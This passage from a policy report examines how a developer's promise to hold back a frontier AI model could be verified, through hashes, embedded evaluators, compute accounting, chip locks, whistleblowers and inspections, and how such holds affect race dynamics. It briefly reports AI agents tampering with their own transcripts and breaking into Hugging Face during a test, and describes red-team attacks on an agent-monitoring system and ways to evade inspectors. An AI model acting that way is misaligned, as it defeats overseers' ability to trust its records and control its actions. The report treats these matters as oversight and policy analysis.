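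Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. A developer could train the model for a few more minutes, or round its weights so that it runs faster, and have an equally useful model whose hash nobody has filed. The proposal partly addresses this by covering a whole family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed its model wasn't covered would face a penalty, but only if someone found out that the model existed.

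A matching hash also doesn't prove that the hashed model answered the test questions. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) makes a similar complaint about published safety tests, because outsiders can't confirm that the system a lab tested is the one they are using. One remedy is for the developer to commit to a particular model and attach a cryptographic proof to each answer showing that this model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic, which built a prototype called FlashProve, suggests in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

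*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the computing overhead of the proofs as 70 to 95 times, so an hour's worth of test answers might need three or four days of computing. That is practical for a few important tests. The proofs show that a model produced certain answers, but they can't show that it produced no others.

*Safety Cases We Can Check Together* also proposes putting an identical copy of the model in escrow and revealing it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are ahead on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the copy against the old hash and repeat the tests. This would suit a policy of holding a model in reserve, since a holder caught exaggerating would lose credibility the next time. However, rivals would have to make their decisions long before they could check.

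### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company uses those models, and talk directly to employees.

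Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, on 18 September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic gives the six-person team equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can make METR redact some sensitive findings. It can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), and METR may disclose whether its findings depend on anything Anthropic removed.

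An evaluator is much more useful to a rival if it does more than repeat the company's view, and METR has already disagreed in public with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

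To check a reserve, evaluators would need a precise claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach for safety claims in general, with developers making statements that evaluators try to verify or falsify. A holder might state, for example, that nobody has run a particular model since 1 December except in two named tests. Evaluators could compare that claim with records of who loaded the weights, interview staff and make unannounced visits.

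Those records may be unreliable. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent a combined three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several in Anthropic's systems in March. The withheld model might also tamper with the records, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their transcripts in July.

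Testing only the finished model would miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators checking a reserve would likewise have to track late checkpoints.

There are no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledged in September. Apollo Research warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

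### Audits under the White House accord

According to Mascellino, the accord that six companies signed on 29 September describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

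An auditor who assesses these controls could also check a promise to hold a model back if the company asked, but the accord doesn't require this. The reports go to the company's own directors, so a rival might learn nothing from them. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, so it doesn't cover any Chinese developer. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

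### Accounting for computing power

Evaluators inside a company can see only what happens there. To find out whether a copy of the model is running elsewhere, inspectors would have to track the chips that could run it. The most detailed review of the options, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), draws on 18 interviews with experts.

In the version of their scheme that could work with existing chips, a developer declares its large groups of AI chips and what it used each one for. Inspectors confirm where the chips are and repeat samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Sensors, such as power meters, measure how heavily the chips are used. The inspectors then add up the declared work and compare it with the sensor readings. If the chips did more work than declared, the developer also used them for something else. IAEA inspectors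 used much the same method to account for South Africa's uranium.

The review covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a later survey of ways to track chips, also focuses on specialised AI chips and leaves out ordinary processors and gaming graphics cards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats three problems separately: verifying where chips are, that no large training runs are taking place, and that evaluations are authentic.

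These accounts are better suited to checking rules about totals. One proposed rule would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates this limit about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. Inspectors could check it with approximate figures, but they would need nearly perfect ones to prove that a single model had stayed idle.

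### Checks built into chips

Some chips already have security features that could help. With secure boot, a chip runs only system software that an agreed party has approved, and that software can keep a signed record of the chip's work.

The other feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine secrets without showing them to each other. The holder supplies its encrypted weights and the inspector supplies encrypted test questions. Both sides read the program that will use this data beforehand, and the hardware is meant to release the data only to that program. The program then outputs a result, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", digitally signed to show its origin. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit.

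Baker and colleagues think these features might allow checks even on small-scale use. A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, and those chips would record everything they did with the model. Alternatively, devices attached to the cables between chips could check whether the traffic matches the declared work.

The lock would come closest to proving that a model was idle, but it isn't ready. According to the review, determined states could probably get round today's versions, and insecure chips might need replacing. An inspector would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The lock would have to be in place before training began, because it can't stop anyone from using an unencrypted copy made before it was installed.

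### Whistleblowers

A person who knows about a secret copy can reveal it without any new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to introduce, but not certain to work, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person who knows independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is over 99% with 100 people, but only about 23% with five. Running a finished model usually takes far fewer people than training one.

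Fear of dismissal could make employees less likely to report that a held-back model is being used. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the reason given was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, employees might now hesitate before telling an outside evaluator about such use. In a government project, someone who told a foreign inspector could be prosecuted for espionage.

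Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the holder's consent, and defectors exposed much of the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes. But the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain about fifteen years into the Soviet violation, and a withheld model would probably be obsolete in far less time.

### Why training is easier to detect

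Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single server with eight recent AI chips. If inspectors could account for the work of a 100,000-chip cluster to within 1%, they would be very likely to notice a secret training run on half the chips. But that 1% margin could still hide the use of 1,000 chips, enough to run 125 copies of the model.

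The amount of computation differs even more. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight to produce each token. This model would need 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to produce a million tokens (roughly seven long novels), which is one fifty-millionth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The holder wouldn't need specialised chips, since about 40 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each could hold the model and run it slowly.

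The useful output can also be very small. A 20-page description of a better training method might take up 60 kilobytes, compared with about a terabyte for the weights. Security staff have some chance of noticing a terabyte leaving the building, but hardly any of noticing a text file. A researcher could also read the description and remember the main idea.

Permitted tests can also produce useful research. To find out whether a model is good at AI research, evaluators have to give it research problems, and a good solution may be worth using. They could choose problems whose answers they already know, although these would reveal less about what the model can do on new ones. They could also keep the model's answers from the company's researchers, but then the staff responsible for the model's safety would have less to study.

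Baker and colleagues think that only the checks on chips and cables, among the methods they review, might catch use on this scale. They doubt that whistleblowers, interviews or power sensors would do so reliably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but the checks that might detect a few secret copies still need a lot of research.

### Twelve inspections

Repeated inspections can make up for weak ones. If a holder is using its model secretly and each monthly inspection has a 20% chance of catching it, the chance of missing it twelve times is 0.8¹², or about 0.07. The chance of catching it within a year is

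1 − 0.8¹² = 0.93.

Under the compliance condition from the start of the report, with *g* = 3 and *c* = 10, a holder complies if the chance of detection is at least 0.3. A year of mediocre inspections gives a higher chance than that.

This assumes that the inspections are independent, so that missing a breach in January doesn't make it any likelier that inspectors will miss it in February. In practice they would probably visit the same buildings and read the same logs each time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the holder has put its copy somewhere that these inspections never reach. If they do reach it, each has a one in three chance of finding it. A single inspection still succeeds 20% of the time, because 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. But the chance of success over a year is now

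0.6 × (1 − (2/3)¹²) = 0.595.

Another year of the same inspections would raise this only to 0.6, because they would still miss a copy kept anywhere inspectors don't look. Adding a different method, such as a whistleblower programme, would help more. If the programme had an independent 50% chance of exposing the breach during the first year, wherever the copy was, the combined figure would be about 0.80.

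Even that may be too optimistic, because it assumes the copy is hidden at random. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected, so a system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part. A holder that knew exactly where inspectors looked would put its copy somewhere else, and the chance of catching it could fall close to zero. Inspectors can counter this by varying what they examine and not announcing it in advance.

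The annual figure also doesn't show how long detection takes. If each monthly inspection independently has a 20% chance of catching a breach, inspectors need five months on average to catch one, which could be longer than the holder's entire lead.

More inspections also bring more false alarms. If each of 12 inspections a year has a 2% chance of wrongly accusing an honest holder, the chance of at least one false accusation that year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Inspectors would need time to investigate each alarm before rivals acted on it.

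### Would a rival trust the holder's inspector?

Anthropic accepts that evaluators should be independent and should not own shares in the company they examine. But it chose its evaluators and is paying Accenture, and an evaluator that hopes to keep the work has some reason to avoid upsetting the client. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

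A competing American company might still accept METR's word. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an exercise that began in February 2026, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. Each company therefore knows something about how METR works, and would want to be treated fairly when its own turn came to be checked.

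The Chinese government has much less reason to trust METR, an American organisation that an American company invited in. Washington could put pressure on both. Even honest evaluators might not know about a copy of the model in a government laboratory. Redactions would make matters worse, because the evidence that a sceptical government would most want to see is often the evidence that would most help other developers. METR reported that both it and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what Anthropic redacted from the October assessment.

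China could ask to send its own inspectors, as Argentina and Brazil do with each other's nuclear plants. Anthropic or the US government would almost certainly refuse to let them near the weights, for the same reasons that have limited arms inspections since the 1920s. A more realistic compromise is a small group of computers that experts from both countries have examined and can guard together. These computers would check the holder's records and report only whether the model is being used. Baker and colleagues list building such computers as work still to be done.

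Inspectors would also attract spies. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An inspector with employee-like access to several companies would be a more valuable target than any one of those companies.

Until both sides trust the same inspectors, a government will probably rely mainly on its own intelligence services. They can watch a rival without its consent, but a spy with enough access to confirm that a model is idle may also be able to steal it.

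## Whether holding back slows a race or speeds it

A rival that completely trusted the inspectors would still have to decide how fast to work, knowing that the holder's model was idle but better than anything the rival had. The effect of a hold on that decision depends partly on what the holder would have done otherwise. Withholding the model probably eases the pressure if the holder would have sold it, but announcing the hold gives the rival a new reason to hurry if the holder would have said nothing.

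### Reasons a hold might slow rivals

A withheld model doesn't take customers from anyone. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes how OpenAI reacted in December 2025, when Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks. Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" internally and moved resources from planned products to the response. If Google had published the scores but kept the model off the market, OpenAI would have had less to lose by waiting, though the scores alone might have alarmed the company.

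Withholding also gives followers less to learn from. AI Futures Project argues that slowing the whole American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Holding a stronger model in reserve only limits distillation, since a thief can still take the model.

The holder can use the time, and the computers that would have served customers, for safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that moves computing power from customers to safety research early in a period of rapid progress. This lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed for full-speed development. Also cutting capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on how much safety research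 with a given amount of computing power reduces the risk, which nobody can measure well. In Gan's model the laboratory still reaches each new capability on the original date, so a hold could make a race safer without slowing it, provided the holder doesn't use the spare computers to develop its next model.

Holding a system back might also show good faith. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common view of AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, visible restraint could make them less likely to. Amodei describes one way restraint might spread between companies. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He thinks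 this works best for the company in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Reasons it might speed them up

A rival learns from an announcement that it is losing, as well as that the goal is reachable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money right away, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The size of the risk did not have the effect the experimenters had planned to test for. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind or had just seen their opponent choose it, and less often when they were ahead.

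A developer that announces it is holding a system in reserve tells its rival that it is both careful and ahead. In the experiment, these two facts had opposite effects. The finding about falling behind is only suggestive, because it came from exploratory analysis of a simple game, but it fits OpenAI's reaction to Gemini. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) takes its title from the same worry, that a company calling its model too dangerous to release is also saying how good the model is.

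Rivals may suspect that the holder has more than it has announced. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others only after a deployment lag. A reserve makes that lag open-ended. If the holder last published test results six months ago and works as fast as its rival, the rival should assume that the holder is now six months beyond those results. (The same model assumes that a capability creates no risk until the lag is over, which looks too optimistic since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.)

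In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't reliably see whether others have stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each firm carries on in the hope that the others will give up first. A promise that leaves internal use unchecked would put rivals in roughly this position.

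### How information about rivals can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

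When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each chooses 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Now suppose everyone's ability becomes public. The leader, ahead by Δ, can afford a safety level of only

*s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1.

If the leading team chose a safety level higher than its lead, the second team could cut its own safety and overtake. A lead of 0.8 therefore allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance. Averaged over all possible pairs of abilities, the lead is one third and the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when nobody knew anything. The information makes the outcome more dangerous in three out of four races between two such teams.

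A developer that discloses a reserve gives rivals this kind of information. In the model, disclosure is safest when the lead is large, because the rival has no hope of catching up by cutting corners on safety. It is worst when the two are close, as the leading American companies usually are. If enmity, *e*, falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can double its safety level to 0.2. So a promise that convinces rivals they have less to fear from losing could offset some of the harm from disclosing the reserve.

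The model is very simple, since the teams choose once and can't respond to each other as the race goes on. They also can't choose to finish the system and leave it unused. A holder's promise to wait may make a rival feel safer than if it expected to lose outright, but only if the rival believes the promise.

### How much the loser has to fear

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds the option to stop. A frontrunner and a rival each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or observe a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. The paper sets a racing player's safety at 0.85.

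In a simplified model, whether a rival races depends on *W*, the value it loses if the other side wins. Winning is worth 1 to the rival, losing is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of winning if both sides hold back. Racing alone raises that to 60% if there is no disaster, but adds a 15% chance of disaster. Holding back is then worth 1 − 0.7*W* to the rival, and racing is worth 0.85 × (1 − 0.4*W*). Racing is better once *W* exceeds about 0.42, so the rival would wait at *W* = 0.3 and race at *W* = 0.8.

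Uncertainty about the technology matters too. If the frontrunner has an advantage Δ and the uncertainty is *σ*, its chance of winning when both hold back is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/*σ*</sup>),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With Δ = 1 and *σ* = 1, the frontrunner wins 73% of the time. If *σ* falls to 0.25, it wins 98% of the time. A rival that doubts whether superintelligence is possible can afford to wait, because the frontrunner's advantage may come to nothing. Evidence of a working system removes much of that doubt, and waiting then means almost certain defeat. The rival might give up at that point, but it might also decide that it has nothing to lose by racing.

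Announcing a powerful model probably raises *W* in the rival's eyes and lowers *σ*. A promise of restraint has to lower *W* by more than the announcement raised it. So far, companies have described their capabilities in far more detail than they have explained how a loser would be protected.

### Two firms choosing when to release

Qi studies release dates directly. Two firms start developing a model at the same time, and each chooses when to release it. The longer a firm works, the better and safer its model becomes, with diminishing returns. Delay is costly because later profits are worth less, and the first firm to release takes most of the market. In the paper's numerical example, a firm that releases at time *t* earns

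*e*<sup>−0.1*t*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>) × its market share.

The first factor is the cost of delay, and the second is the model's quality as a fraction of the best it could ever be. The first to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%, but they split it equally if they release together.

A firm with no competitor would wait until *t* = 2.40, when its model had reached 91% of its possible quality. Two competitors can't wait that long, because either could take 70% of the market by releasing slightly earlier. Each keeps moving its release earlier until releasing first is worth no more than following later. Both release at *t* = 0.38, at 32% of possible quality.

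The paper doesn't consider a reserve, but its formula can be used to work out the effect of one. If one firm makes a binding promise not to release first, its rival no longer has to hurry. The rival waits until 2.40 and earns 0.50, and the firm that promised follows at once and earns 0.21. Both earn more than the 0.15 each would have earned by releasing together at 0.38, and the public gets better models.

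But the promise has to be binding, because just before 2.40 the holder could more than double its earnings, from 0.21 to 0.50, by releasing first. A rival that expects this won't wait. Qi finds that firms ignore commitments that nothing enforces, but that credible ones, where others can observe and punish an early release, can support a longer wait.

A finished model in reserve could also slow a rival's release by making it less profitable to go first. The first firm gets 70% of the market because customers get used to its product. If a holder can launch its own model on the same day, customers have little time to do so. If this reduces the first firm's share to 55%, the date at which the two competitors would release moves from 0.38 to about 1.05, and the quality rises from 32% to 65%.

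These results rest on two assumptions that don't fit a model held in reserve well. Qi assumes that a better model does less harm, but a developer usually holds a model back because its abilities are dangerous. Qi also assumes that firms gain nothing from a model until they release it, which leaves out the value of internal use. More competitors would bring the release date forward, and a promise by one of them would have little effect on the others.

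The paper's most surprising result is that a compulsory delay can give the public a worse model on the same date. If a regulator made firms stop work on a model and wait 0.19 before releasing it, they would declare it finished at 0.19, with 17% of its possible quality, and release it at 0.38 as before. This happens only if development freezes during the wait. If firms can keep improving the model, the delay makes it better.

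### What waiting periods achieve

Amodei's proposed waiting period would let development continue but restrict how a company uses its newest model. Two sets of estimates, both published within two days of his November essay, suggest how much time this would gain.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
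|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

The first two columns of results come from Lifland at the AI Futures Project, and the last from Gould and Bostock. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the project's forecasting model, defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

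The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström makes the optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. If all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 60 days would add 360. Gould and Bostock's figures are less than half as large.

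For example, suppose the newest model lets researchers work twice as fast as they could without AI, and the previous one lets them work 1.8 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, they do 90% of the work they would have done with the new model, so they lose six days. The delay grows at the later milestones because a model that is 60 days old is further behind when progress is faster. If the older model made researchers only 1.2 times as fast, they would lose 24 days during the same wait.

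The estimates differ mainly because they measure the time to different milestones. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days, or about four months, falls inside Lifland's range for white-collar work, but this is not independent confirmation because they used the AI Futures Project's own model. The starting date also matters. Lifland assumes the rule begins in January 2027, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers sometime that year if nobody deliberately slows down. A rule introduced so late would affect only a few models before the first milestone.

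Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. They assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's trial covers only models that advance the frontier. A real waiting period could achieve less than the table suggests, although it could achieve more if an agency lengthened it.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining seems to have an even smaller effect, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland modelled the delay and got a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, which he thinks is slightly too low. annawang decided against a rule that delays training, partly because improvements in methods would build up unused during the delay.

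A reserve that covers only external release wouldn't achieve even these delays, since the holder's researchers could use the new model at once. One that also bars internal use would do more, and would resemble what elifland and romeo call a freeze, which caps the ability of any model a company may use for AI research. A waiting period only delays improvements to the model researchers use, but they stop under a freeze, so its loss grows every month the hold lasts.

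Limits on research appear to slow a race more than limits on release. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting companies to spending 15% of their computing power on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving their successors) by a year. Companies would use more of their computers to serve customers instead. Parrack (2026) likewise uses "pacing" in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* to mean slowing research while deployment continues. A reserve that covers only release stops deployment while research continues, so it restrains the part of the business that contributes less to the race.

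Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a stricter version of Brinton's remedy, under which a company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. A company could still hold a model in reserve, but it would have much less reason to.

### A six-month lead held for a year

Suppose a leader finishes a model, announces it, and promises to hold it back for a year or until its rival deploys something comparable. The rival is six months behind and will deploy its own model as soon as it is ready.

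If the announcement has no effect on the rival, the rival deploys its model after six months, which triggers the leader's release. The leader has then held back for only half of the year it promised, but the public has still had six months without the capability, and defenders could have used that time to prepare. If the leader kept working at its rival's speed, it is still six months ahead.

Now suppose that disclosure cuts the rival's remaining time by a third, because the rival drops some dead ends and its investors put in more money. The rival deploys after four months, so the leader is only four months ahead and the hold ends eight months early. The hold has still kept the capability from the public for four months longer than an immediate release would have. But the rival has the capability two months sooner than if the leader had stayed silent, and it has probably spent less of its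 time on safety.

The announcement might also make the rival more relaxed. If the lead is *L* months, disclosure cuts the remaining time by a fraction *f*, and reduced pressure then lengthens it by a fraction *r*, the rival deploys after

*L*(1 − *f*)(1 + *r*) months.

If *f* is one third, the rival would have to take 50% longer just to get back to six months. For the hold to last the full year, the rival would have to take three times as long, or twice as long even with no spillover. A one-sided promise is unlikely to slow a company that wants to win by that much, so the length of the hold depends mostly on the length of the lead.

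Whether a leader can regain a lost lead, and how quickly, depends on the rival. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. A leader with that advantage could regain two months of lost lead in a little over two months. It might never regain them against another American company with similar computing power.

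Disclosure also looks better if the leader would otherwise have sold the model. A sale would show just as clearly that the capability was reachable, and would also let the rival distil the model, so the four months are then a gain. The argument for secrecy is strongest when the leader could have kept the model secret for six months, which is hard in companies whose staff talk to journalists.

### What comes out when the trigger is pulled

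The holder keeps developing models while it waits. If it finishes a new one every two months, then by the fourth month of the second example it has two successors as well as the original. A promise that ends when a rival deploys would let the holder release the newest. The public would go from having none of these abilities to having all of them at once, with no chance to learn from the weaker versions.

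AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a restriction on training to lead to rapid progress later: the restriction must end suddenly, and progress must be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been. A reserve of undeployed models meets the first condition by design. It meets the second even more easily than a limit on training does, because the holder has already built the models and needs only enough chips to serve them. The Soviet Union did much the same in 1961, when it spent months preparing nuclear tests during a moratorium and then carried them out in a rush.

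If several developers make the same promise, one deployment can free all of them to release. Developers already tend to release models at around the same time. Qi notes that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models in November 2025, within about two weeks of each other by the paper's dates. After a long joint hold, each developer would have several generations of models ready, and each would lose customers if it released last. Safety teams would have to check all of these models while their companies competed to launch them.

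The prospect of such a release might deter the first developer from deploying, since its model could be out of date the same day. It could also make every developer nervous, and one that thinks a rival is about to deploy has a reason to go first. Schelling raised a similar objection to relying on the ability to rearm.

A narrower promise would reduce the jump. The holder could commit to releasing only a model comparable to the one its rival has deployed, and to keeping anything stronger in reserve until a rival matched that too. In the second example, it would release the original model after four months and keep both successors. The public would get the new abilities one step at a time. But the holder would be competing with its second- or third-best model while its researchers used the best one, and its rival would know that it had a stronger model in reserve.
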